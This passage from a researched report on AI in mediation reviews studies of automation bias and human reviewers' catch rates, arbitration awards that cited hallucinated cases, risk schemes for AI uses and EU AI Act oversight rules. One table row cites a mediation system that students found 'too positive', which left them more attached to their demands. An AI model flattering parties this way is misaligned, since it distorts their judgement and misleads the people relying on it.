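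Each participant completed four rounds. In the first there was no AI advice. In the others a simulated AI recommended one applicant of each race (neutral), applicants of only one race (severe bias), or a mix with roughly the bias that the team had measured in real models (moderate bias). The University of Washington, where most of the team work, summarises what happened:

| AI advice | What participants did |
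|---|---|
| None | Chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates |
| Neutral | Chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates |
| Moderately biased | Shared the AI's preference, whichever group it favoured |
| Severely biased | Followed the AI's picks about 90% of the time |

The people in this experiment showed almost no racial preference until they saw the software's biased recommendations, and as reviewers they removed very little of that bias. Even when the software recommended only one race, which is fairly obvious bias, agreement fell only to about 90%, although Wilson's summary is that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. Some participants who considered the AI's recommendations low in quality or unimportant still followed its bias under certain conditions.

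Participants may have used the AI's suggestion as a tie-breaker, and they lost nothing by doing so because the four applicants were equally good. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about cases where the documents clearly favour one side. But mediators often face near-ties, such as which of two plausible accounts to open with or which of two reasonable proposals to raise first. A slight bias in the software could decide many of these choices without anyone making an identifiable mistake.

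This bias would also be hard to detect in a single case. A tool's tendency to list the employer's claims first, for example, becomes visible only across many disputes, and mediators who work alone on confidential files rarely get to compare them.

People follow biased advice even when the right answer is plain. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments from 2023, participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells. Unaided participants found this easy. Those helped by a biased AI made more errors on the images where its advice was wrong, and almost none on the rest.

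In a later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of participants reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI making errors, as did 93% of those the researchers had warned beforehand. So most people know that the tool is fallible, but knowing this doesn't tell them which answer is wrong. The participants who accepted the biased advice most freely also tended to rate it as more helpful, so a mediator's satisfaction with her software is poor evidence that she is catching its mistakes.

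### Wrong advice to professionals

Teachers and doctors, who check work as part of their jobs, have also done poorly at catching errors. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece with an average of almost 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own grade.

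The proposed grade of 5 was always wrong by three points. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too generous. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one.

| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "algorithm" |
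|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, compared with about 14% in the raw averages. For the generous grade, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

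The amount of error that remained under either label matters more than the label itself. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off. Teachers had the answer key in front of them, but on average they removed about half of the error when the initial grade was too harsh and less than half when it was too generous. Some of the remaining error may be ordinary disagreement about marking, since a teacher can have reasons not to grade strictly by the number of correct answers. Still, once teachers had seen a number, most of their final grades did not get all the way back to the fair grade, and the same could easily happen with a machine-made settlement figure.

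Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh algorithm but not the generous one because harshness itself comes across as a sign of competence. They asked about the teachers' perceptions only after the grading, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it holds in mediation, a pessimistic estimate of a party's chances in court would get less scrutiny than an optimistic one. Mediators often want a sobering number to show an overconfident party, which gives them another reason not to question a pessimistic estimate.

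A medical trial tested reviewers on text from an actual LLM. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the randomised trial, whose participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

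In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The share of cases in which their first-choice diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages may understate the harm, because half the advice given to the second group was good. If the 76.1% covers all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with good advice, the second group's physicians averaged only about 62% on the other three. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and had recently taken a course on this exact problem.

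The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better with none. A study by Jabbour and colleagues also tested clinicians without AI, and they were right 73.0% of the time, as McKnight's Senior Living reported. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased model's predictions recovered only about two points, which was not statistically significant.

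### Good advice that reviewers waste

Reviewers also reject advice that is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working separately. The combination tended to do well where people were better than the AI, but human involvement tended to lower the result where the AI was better. Decision tasks typically showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

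A reviewer can make the final results worse even if she catches many of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but also overrules 10% of its correct answers. The final result is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of cases, four percentage points below the AI alone. To break even, she would have to overrule no more than about one correct answer in 18, and the limit would be stricter if the AI were more accurate.

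Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar with 50 physicians trained in family, internal or emergency medicine. The median score was 76% for those with access to an LLM and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. Access gave the physicians almost no benefit even though, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out, the LLM by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

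Physicians had trouble telling good advice from bad in both studies, following wrong advice in Qazi's and failing to benefit from correct advice in Goh's. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, suggests that physicians can avoid some of these mistakes when they are told how accurate the model is. Those who received this information, including a rating for each recommendation, scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

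The meta-analysis applies only partly to mediation. Its distinction between deciding and creating gives some reason to be more hopeful about mediators who use software to help draft terms than about those who use it to judge the strength of a claim. But "the better of the two" assumes a correct answer, and most of what a mediator decides has none. The meta-analysis also covers only research published before mid-2023, when few of the systems studied were LLMs.

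### Failures outside the laboratory

The clearest field case is an arbitration in Quebec. In August 2025 an arbitrator ruled for a health authority in its dispute with a clinic. More than eight months later, in April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. According to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026), the first arbitrator had cited nonexistent court decisions supplied by a generative AI tool.

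Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* says the arbitration award relied exclusively on hallucinated and irrelevant authorities, which the court found breached procedural fairness. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first AI-drafted award that a state court has set aside.

Nonexistent judgments are about the easiest AI error to catch, but the arbitrator, a professional whose name was on the award, still missed them. We can't tell from this case how often arbitrators miss false citations, because nobody counts the ones they find and delete before issuing an award.

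In a second case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve asked a federal court in California to throw out the award. In his petition, filed in April 2025, he alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write the award, and he pointed to statements that he said had no basis in the record. The petition is one party's account and doesn't establish what the arbitrator did. But it shows how hard such a claim is to prove when the evidence is an odd phrase or an unsupported fact instead of a citation that anyone can look up.

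Both disputes became public because arbitration, although private, ends in a written decision. The loser has reason to search it for mistakes, and a court can annul it. A mediator issues no decision, so if her software overstates the builder's chances in court, the only trace may be a sceptical question she asks the owner in a private meeting. The owner doesn't know that the software's analysis prompted the question, and the builder never hears it.

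Confidentiality makes AI errors even less likely to be discovered. Many jurisdictions restrict the use in court of what people said in mediation, and settlement agreements often forbid the parties to discuss the terms. A settlement distorted by an AI error also looks like an ordinary compromise. If the builder accepts $2 million when accurate information would have got it $2.4 million, there is no second negotiation to compare with the first. When talks fail, people can explain the failure in many other ways. The lack of known AI failures in mediation is therefore almost no evidence that reviewers are catching them.

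### Would an experienced mediator do better?

These experiments may underestimate mediators. A mediator who has handled thirty construction disputes knows what a delay claim normally contains, and a UN envoy who has dealt with two commanders for years will notice if the software confuses them. Both can ask the parties about anything that looks odd, and they may have days to prepare. They also have more at stake than someone who was paid £1.95 to check emissions tables.

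Experience helps reviewers catch machine errors, at least with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
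|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners when the AI was wrong, but they still misread most of those mammograms. When the AI was right, the three groups performed almost the same. A manager who watched them work with a mostly accurate tool could not have told who would cope with its errors. The study is small, and its tool erred on nearly a third of cases, which is not typical, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

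Among the Greek teachers, years of experience made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who felt confident with technology, and close to zero in each comparison group. These comparisons are uncertain because some of the error ranges overlap, but they give no reason to assign the review to whichever colleague is best with computers. Humanities teachers also deferred more than science teachers. This is a concern for mediation, because judging a dispute is closer to grading an essay than to grading a physics problem.

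People who know a little about AI may be more likely to trust it too much than people who know nothing about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested this in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Beck and colleagues cite the study as evidence that both knowledge of AI and task difficulty affect whether people trust it too much or too little.

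The participants were members of the public, not officials or negotiators, but the curve would be consistent with what happened to the physicians after their 20-hour course. It is also a reason to be cautious about a mediation team whose only preparation is an afternoon's introduction to ChatGPT.

Having more time probably helps too, though the evidence is weaker than one might expect. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer missed fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but they also raised more false alarms. Without the adjustment, time and accuracy were unrelated. According to an editorial on Jabbour's study, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the usual time pressure in medicine is likely to make the errors worse. Such pressure would affect a mediator who consults the software during a break much more than one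 who reads the file the week before.

None of the experiments involved real stakes, so they cannot settle that part of the objection. Having his reputation at stake did not prevent the Quebec arbitrator's mistake, but his is only one case, and arbitrators who avoid such mistakes because they fear embarrassment don't make the news.

The objection is strongest for errors that take local knowledge to catch. The online workers did worst on tables that required knowledge they didn't have, and someone who worked in emissions reporting would presumably have done far better. The CSIS researchers caught the LLM's mistake about human rights clauses because they knew the subject. An expert can also notice that something is missing. A construction mediator, for example, expects notices of delay in the file and may ask where they are if the chronology contains none.

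This kind of knowledge helps only when the error contradicts something the reviewer already knows. The envoy can tell that the software has mixed up the commanders, but her experience won't help her notice that it has misreported a recent letter she hasn't read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output, and that people in general defer more as the output becomes harder to verify. An experienced mediator should therefore catch more errors within her field than the people in most of these experiments did, but may do no better than they did on the details of a new file.

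### What reviewers are likely to catch in a mediation file

The experiments cover some of the errors in an AI analysis much better than others.

| Error | Will a reviewer catch it? | Nearest evidence | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or miscopied fact | Often, if she opens the source | 77% to 82% in the emissions task | Well for dates and sums, less well when the source is buried in a long file |
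| Statement that is wrong only in context, including a cultural or political default | Seldom without knowledge of the subject | 31% in the emissions task | The need for knowledge carries over, the percentage does not |
| Framing bias | Rarely | Participants in the hiring experiment adopted moderate bias in either direction | Fairly well for close calls, less for clear ones |
| False precision | In part | Teachers corrected only about half of a harsh grade | The pull of a number probably does, but a settlement has no answer key |
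| Sycophancy | Unknown | Students found Bergen and Kraus's system "too positive", yet left its sessions more attached to their demands | Directly relevant, but it concerns parties, not reviewers |
| Advice without context | Unknown | None of these experiments tested it | An experienced mediator has the best chance, since she knows what to ask |
| Omission | Unknown, probably rarely | See below | Poorly |

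The order of the rows is better supported than any of the percentages, which come from people with different skills from mediators, working on much shorter documents. Reviewers do best when they can compare one statement with one source, and worse when they have to apply a rule or notice a pattern. This difference is likely to hold for mediators too, because it depends on what the check requires rather than on who does it.

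The largest gap in the evidence concerns omissions. In nearly every experiment, the error was on the screen, where a careful reader could question it. Wilson and colleagues came closest to testing an omission, because their biased AI left qualified applicants off its list of recommendations. Participants could still see those applicants' résumés, but mostly passed them over. A mediator who reads only the summary of the hotel dispute can't see the site manager's email.

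## Deciding which uses to allow and how much review each needs

A mediation team needs a list of the AI uses it will allow and a level of review for each. Deciding whether to allow a use comes before choosing how to review it, because some outputs are easy to check and others can do harm even after someone has checked them. For example, a mediator who can't count on noticing a missing email has to decide whether software should write the chronology at all. Two recent schemes can help, though they disagree about drafting the settlement.

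### Two ways of sorting the uses

McLaughlin presented his scheme in February 2026 at a colloquium of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law. He sorts tasks into three tiers by how well the evidence supports using AI. He finds strong evidence for using AI in administrative and preparatory tasks, mixed evidence for using it in analysis and strategy, and evidence against using it in interpersonal and culturally embedded tasks. The Slaw column, from June 2026, instead rates 11 uses by risk and attaches a safeguard to each. For example, it rates role-play with an invented dispute as low-risk and a settlement recommendation as high-risk.

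The table classifies six uses from the hotel dispute under both schemes. Neither scheme lists all six, so some placements are inferences from the nearest category.

| Use | McLaughlin's tier | Slaw's risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a chronology from the file | Administrative, strong evidence | Moderate |
| Making a table of the parties' positions | Administrative, strong evidence | Moderate |
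| Rewording an angry message before passing it on | Between analytical and interpersonal | Moderate |
| Estimating a settlement range | Analytical, mixed evidence | High |
| Transcribing a live session | Not placed | High |
| Drafting the settlement terms | Administrative if the language is standard | High |

Both schemes call for caution about the settlement range, but they differ on drafting. McLaughlin classes drafting standardised settlement language as an administrative task. Yet he also reports that lawyers scored 79.7% at marking up and revising contracts, compared with 65.0% for the best AI tool. Revising a contract is closer to drafting a settlement than summarising a file is.

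Standard language can also be wrong for the deal. Suppose the software adds a common clause in which the builder gives up all claims connected with the hotel, but the builder has billed separately for the car park and never agreed to drop that bill. The clause reads well, but once both sides sign, the builder may lose that money. Slaw's high rating is the better guide here. The column tells mediators to confirm every term with the parties and involve their lawyers where appropriate.

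Slaw is arguably the more lenient of the two on angry messages. The builder might say, "One more lie and I'm going to court." Software could turn this into "the builder has concerns about communication", which removes a threat that the owner needs to hear. Slaw warns against this softening but still rates the use as moderate. That seems fair if the builder sees the new wording before the owner does, because he can object at once.

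Ranking uses by the software's capability leaves out a risk of transcription. People may speak less freely when a machine is recording them, even if the software gets every word right. Slaw therefore asks for the participants' informed agreement and for clear limits on storage and access.

A team can use both schemes, McLaughlin's tiers for a rough idea of how many errors to expect and Slaw's levels for a rough idea of how much harm an error would do.

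The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* is stricter than either about asking AI for the odds in court. It lets mediators use AI to help identify the parties' alternatives to a settlement but tells them not to ask it which side is legally stronger or what settlement is fair. A mediator who followed it could ask AI what a trial in the hotel case would involve, but not whether the builder has an 80% chance of winning.

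### The case for light review

The best argument for light review comes from document work, where AI tools have outscored lawyers. In the Vals test of February 2025, according to McLaughlin, the best tool scored 94.8% on questions about documents and the lawyers scored 70.1%. The gap on summaries was slightly wider. In a 2018 LawGeex test, software reviewed non-disclosure agreements in 26 seconds, while lawyers took 92 minutes. If a mediator would write a worse summary than the AI tool, spending hours checking the tool's summary may help little, and she could make it worse by overruling correct entries.

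Supporters can add that AI has done well at parts of the mediator's job. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes statements that people with divided opinions might all accept. McLaughlin reports that in a study with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and participants preferred the AI's statements to human ones 56% of the time. *Robots in the Middle* found that GPT-4o matched or outperformed people in 62% of its choices of how to intervene, and that raters mostly liked the LLM's messages at least as well as the human ones.

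In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 online workers a conversation from a simulated dispute between an online seller and a buyer who had expected a different basketball jersey. The workers compared two possible interventions, one by GPT-4 and one by a novice human mediator, without being told which was which. They preferred GPT-4's by 71 to 35. But the workers were bystanders, and neither the buyer nor the seller received the messages.

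Hale and Gratch tested AI in a live version of the same dispute. In each of 164 disputes, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, novice human mediators handled 50, and 59 had no mediator. In the AI-mediated disputes, a small GPT-5 model rated the need for intervention from 1 to 10 after each message, and a larger model wrote to the parties if the rating was above 7. The AI suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in return for a corrected review, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI stepped in, but did not fall significantly after a human mediator stepped in.

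These results are limited evidence that AI mediation works. Talks broke down in 47.3% of disputes with the AI, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a novice human mediator, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Because the novices did no better than having no mediator, outperforming them shows little. The emotions were scored by another LLM, whose scores correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), and the measure of negative emotion combined all three. Both the AI and the human mediators could also see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, whereas a real mediator has to learn each side's priorities by talking to them.

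The human baselines explain much of the difficulty in applying this research to professional mediation.

| Comparison | What the AI did | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vals | Answered questions about legal documents and summarised them | Lawyers |
| Habermas Machine | Wrote statements for a group to agree on | Untrained volunteers |
| *Robots in the Middle* | Chose interventions and wrote messages | Annotators with varying legal knowledge |
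| Hale and colleagues | Chose when to step in and wrote a message | Novices from an online platform |
| Hale and Gratch | Mediated a live text dispute | Novices from an online platform, and no mediator |

Bergen and Kraus did use professional mediators, but only to prepare students for a dispute.

The case for light review is therefore strong only for finding and summarising facts in documents. Even there, the best tool tested scored 94.8%, which means it got about one answer in 20 wrong, and a mediator may not have that tool. In research on US company filings, which takes several steps, lawyers scored 70.1% and the best AI scored 55.2%. A mediator who asks what a contract says about delay may need only a quick look at the clause to check the answer. If she asks who caused the delay, the answer takes several steps to work out, so light review is harder to justify.

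### The case for a human who decides

The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) cover uses by mediators, parties, lawyers and institutions. According to Slaw, they allow for AI in tasks ranging from administration to risk analysis and settlement drafting, with safeguards for confidentiality, neutrality and the parties' control over the outcome. They include a sample statement in which users confirm that they will not treat AI output as final authority.

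The argument for this approach is that a settlement often depends on things that no document contains. Slaw's column gives the example of a commercial dispute in which one party needs an acknowledgement that has no obvious price. In the hotel case, the owner might accept a smaller discount for the delay if the builder apologised in front of the hotel's investors. Software given only the contract and the site records could not detect this, but the mediator might learn it from an informal remark.

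Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, makes the more ambitious argument that mediators and machines can correct each other. In armed conflicts, the parties' statements, social media and public consultations can produce more text than a mediation team can read. But leaders may hide their real intentions in public, and the decisive conversations often happen off the record. Historical data also limits a machine to solutions people have already tried and recorded. Hirblinger points out that data on gender equality in conflicts was rare before the UN Security Council passed a resolution on women, peace and security in 2000, so a model trained on older records would have learned little about women's well-being.

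His example from Yemen shows how much an apparently automatic analysis depends on human judgement. The UN envoy's team worked with data scientists and legal anthropologists to analyse notes from meetings with the conflict parties. People wrote the notes, chose the main topics and set the statistical parameters. The software then used the language in the notes to measure how far apart the parties' positions were. Two parties who both demand "sovereignty" but mean opposite things by it might look close on this measure, and the mediation team would have to notice the difference. In a related project with online focus groups, the software had trouble with regional Arabic dialects, which gave human analysts another reason to check it.

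Software can also help mediators correct their own bias. Hirblinger notes that it can detect an author's stance and identify misleading or propagandistic language. A mediator could use it to check her own briefing note and find that she has reported the government's claims as facts and the rebels' claims as allegations. She might otherwise miss this because the note would sound right to her.

Mutual correction works only if the mediator and the machine make different mistakes. Their mistakes may not stay different, since people in the hiring experiment took on the software's bias. Hirblinger proposes a research agenda and does not test whether the correction happens. His article also predates ChatGPT, so some of the technical limits he describes may matter less now, but even a better model can't analyze a conversation that nobody recorded.

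He also asks who the humans in the loop are. In peace talks they may be a small group of mediators and computer scientists, while the people living with the conflict have no say in how the software sorts their views. In commercial and family mediation there may be only one person in the loop. A contributor to Brazilian guidelines on AI in mediation observes in Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot* that this person is the mediator, not a separate reviewer. A mediator who uses the software because she is short of time must therefore also find time to question its output.

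### The case for keeping AI out of some tasks

For some tasks, accuracy may be irrelevant. McLaughlin cites research on empathy, including nine studies with 6,282 participants, which suggests that AI-written responses can make people feel heard, but that the effect drops significantly when they learn that a machine wrote them. The drop matters most for responses that involve an exchange of emotion, which he considers most central to mediation. If a mediator sends a grieving widow a message of sympathy written by an LLM, disclosing this may take away much of the message's value, but hiding it risks the widow's trust in the whole process.

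Julie Hawke, a peacebuilding researcher writing for the Kroc Institute in 2026, makes a similar point about armed conflict. She argues that dialogue works when participants feel heard, and that an accurate summary of their views is no substitute. Villagers who spend a day telling a mediator about their dead may care a lot whether anyone was listening. Hawke does not oppose AI, and she describes Sudanese practitioners who trained their own tool to detect hate speech. She wants people to decide where a tool fits into their process rather than change the process to suit the tool.

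Neutrality is another reason to limit AI use. Slaw warns that if one party's brief is more detailed or forceful, an AI summary may give that party's version more weight. The Cardozo Journal of Conflict Resolution's *AI Mediation* adds that without confidentiality, a party with more knowledge or money could use mediation to extract information from a less experienced opponent. A mediator can reduce both risks with careful prompts and secure software. But if the owner finds out that a chatbot ranked his arguments as weaker, he may stop trusting the mediator even if the ranking was reasonable.

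Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes faulty tools seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. He would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then approve or reject it.

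Green wrote about governments, which can impose decisions on people who never agreed to the algorithm. Parties to a mediation can refuse to settle, so the case for public approval is weaker, and confidentiality would also make that approval difficult to seek. Green's demand for evidence still applies. A mediation centre that advertises "human review of every output" should know how many errors its reviewers catch before the parties rely on that claim.

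These arguments justify keeping AI away from tasks where the parties care who is doing the work, such as listening to a grievance or judging whether an apology is sincere. They are much weaker for compiling a chronology, because few people want a mediator to sort 800 site records by hand as a sign of respect. They are also weaker where the alternative is no mediator at all, as Hale and colleagues suggest when they describe mediators as expensive and hard to find.

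### A rule for comparing the tool with unaided work

A short calculation can help a team choose among these positions for a particular task:

Errors remaining = errors in the output × (1 − catch rate)

The team compares the result with the number of errors the mediator would make without the tool. Suppose an AI summary contains 10 errors and she catches 50% of them, which leaves 5. If she would have made 4 errors by herself, the tool makes her less accurate. She would have to catch 60% of the tool's errors to match her accuracy without it, since 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

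The case for light review depends on the AI's output containing few errors, and the case for having a human decide depends on that person catching most of them. People who want to keep AI out of some tasks can accept both assumptions and still object, because a party who learns that a machine wrote the mediator's words can lose trust even if the output contains no errors.

Better software helps less if the mediator checks it less. Suppose the old version made 10 errors and she caught half of them, leaving 5. The new version makes only 5 errors, but she has come to trust it and catches only 10% of them, leaving 4.5, almost as many as before. These numbers are invented, but research on complacency gives good reason to expect people to check somewhat less when a tool is usually right.

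Counting errors also gives a misspelled name the same weight as a missing contract. A better version of the rule gives each type of error its own catch rate and a weight for the harm it would do. Here is an invented example for the hotel summary, in which a wrong date has a weight of 1.

| Error | Number in the output | Catch rate | Errors remaining | Harm per error | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
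| Wrong date or sum | 6 | 80% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| True fact that misleads without its context | 3 | 30% | 2.1 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Missing key document | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Total | 10 | | 4.2 | | 20.7 |

Suppose that without the tool the mediator would get four dates wrong and misread one clause. That makes 5 errors, with a total harm of 4 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 9. With the tool, she ends up with fewer errors (4.2 on average) but more than twice the total harm.

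The comparison depends heavily on omissions. If she would also have missed one key document when reading alone, the harm of her unaided work rises from 9 to 19, and the two methods become almost equally harmful. The lawyers' low scores on summarising suggest that this is quite possible. The 80% and 30% are close to what online workers achieved when checking emissions figures, but the 10% for omissions is a guess because the experiments barely tested them. A team that can't estimate its catch rate can still calculate the rate at which both methods would do equal harm, then consider whether it could realistically achieve that rate.

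The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the mediator changes two correct dates to wrong ones during her review, the team should add those two errors to the remaining total.

#### Counting the time saved

Reading Chuan's 1,107-page file would take a person over nine hours. Replacing that reading with software and four hours of checking would save the parties about $3,000 if the mediator charges $600 an hour. In the hotel dispute, misjudging the builder's odds by one percentage point moves the midpoint by $40,000, so saving $3,000 is a poor reason to accept one more error of that size. The mediator would do better to spend two of the five saved hours on the documents behind the most important entries.

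An AI tool should always be compared with what would really happen without it, which is often worse than a careful expert with plenty of time. If a divorcing couple can pay for only three hours of mediation, the mediator won't have time to read the whole file, so an AI summary should be compared with a hurried skim. In a peace process with thousands of written comments from the public, most of the comments might go unread without the tool.

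#### Applying the rule to the six uses

The chronology and the table of positions are worth allowing in most large cases. They save a lot of time, and the mediator can trace most entries to a document. They still need a thorough review, because a missing document or slanted wording would affect everything that follows. Rewording a message needs only a light review if the speaker approves the result.

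Estimating the settlement range is harder to justify because there is no correct figure to check against, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. A team should allow it only if the mediator treats the output as private preparation and can identify the assumptions, change them and see how much the estimate changes. If the tool produces a single number with no explanation, she should not use it.

Transcription requires the parties' agreement first. A few transcription errors may not matter in the mediator's own notes, but they matter a great deal in a record that someone might later quote. Of the six uses, drafting settlement terms needs the most review, by the parties and any lawyers they have. An AI draft may not be worth the risk for a couple without lawyers, because they have the most to lose from a wrong clause and are the least likely to notice it.

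### What the law requires

Rules on confidentiality, data protection and professional conduct already apply to mediators who use AI, but McLaughlin notes that lawmakers and professional bodies wrote them without AI in mind. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include, under point 8(a) of Annex III, AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts, as well as AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution".

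A recital to the Act limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. *Clashing Frameworks* notes that the Act does not distinguish between types of alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission drew that distinction in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), the draft treats arbitration as usually covered, because an award binds the parties, and mediation as typically not covered, because its outcome does not in itself bind them.

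That line is hard to apply to mediation, because a settlement binds nobody until the parties sign it, but then it is normally a contract, and in some places a court can turn it into an order. Under the draft, the question depends on national law, so a mediator who works with court-approved settlements may not be exempt. Aceris Law points to a separate condition, that the system must be intended for use by a body that resolves disputes. The draft includes commercial arbitration institutions among these bodies, which the Wolters Kluwer post criticises because institutions administer cases rather than decide them.

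Whether a tool is high-risk also depends on its task. In a court, a tool that drafts a decision or suggests how a precedent applies to the facts would be high-risk, while one that searches a large body of evidence and produces a chronology would not. Point 8(a) also does not cover tools for the parties' own lawyers. If the builder's lawyer brought an AI estimate of 80% to the mediation, the high-risk rules would therefore not apply to the software that produced it, however much the figure influenced the talks.

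For systems that do qualify, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override the output. Laws rarely mention this problem explicitly, but the results from the trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness is a weak remedy.

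These duties have not started. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Wolters Kluwer gives their new start date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the kind a mediation centre would use. The amendments also rewrote a duty that applies whether or not a system is labelled high-risk. Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A mediation centre might meet that duty with a short course, which would not measure how well its mediators catch errors.

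### What professional guidance adds

Professional guidance applies to many mediators whom the Act's high-risk rules would not cover. The Wolters Kluwer article on Brazil compares several sets of rules and finds that they agree on the main principles, including human supervision and care with confidential information. Agreement is easier because "human supervision" can mean anything from opening every source to looking briefly at the screen.

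The Family Mediation Council tells mediators to check AI outputs manually but gives no method. Its standards board says it can't assess individual tools because there are too many and they change too quickly. That is reasonable, but a mediator with an AI-generated financial summary still has to decide for herself whether to check the totals, check the bank statements behind them or look for missing accounts.

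The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) issued guidance for mediators, arbitrators, lawyers and judges. According to UMass Amherst's *UMass-Based Center Issues New Guidance on AI Use in Dispute Resolution*, the guidance calls for consistent human oversight and holds practitioners responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. It also includes a checklist for evaluating a tool before using it, which covers access, fairness, legal compliance and data protection. Choosing a good tool should reduce the number of errors in the output, but it doesn't increase the share of errors that reviewers catch.

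| Guidance | What it requires of the human | What it offers on method |
|---|---|---|
| IBA (2025) | Not to treat AI output as final authority | General safeguards and a sample statement |
| Family Mediation Council (2026) | To use judgement and check outputs manually | Advice to test new tools before use |
| NCTDR and ICODR | To oversee AI consistently and remain responsible | A checklist for choosing tools |
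| Singapore Mediation Centre (2026) | To verify every output before relying on it or sharing it | Specific checks for several kinds of document |

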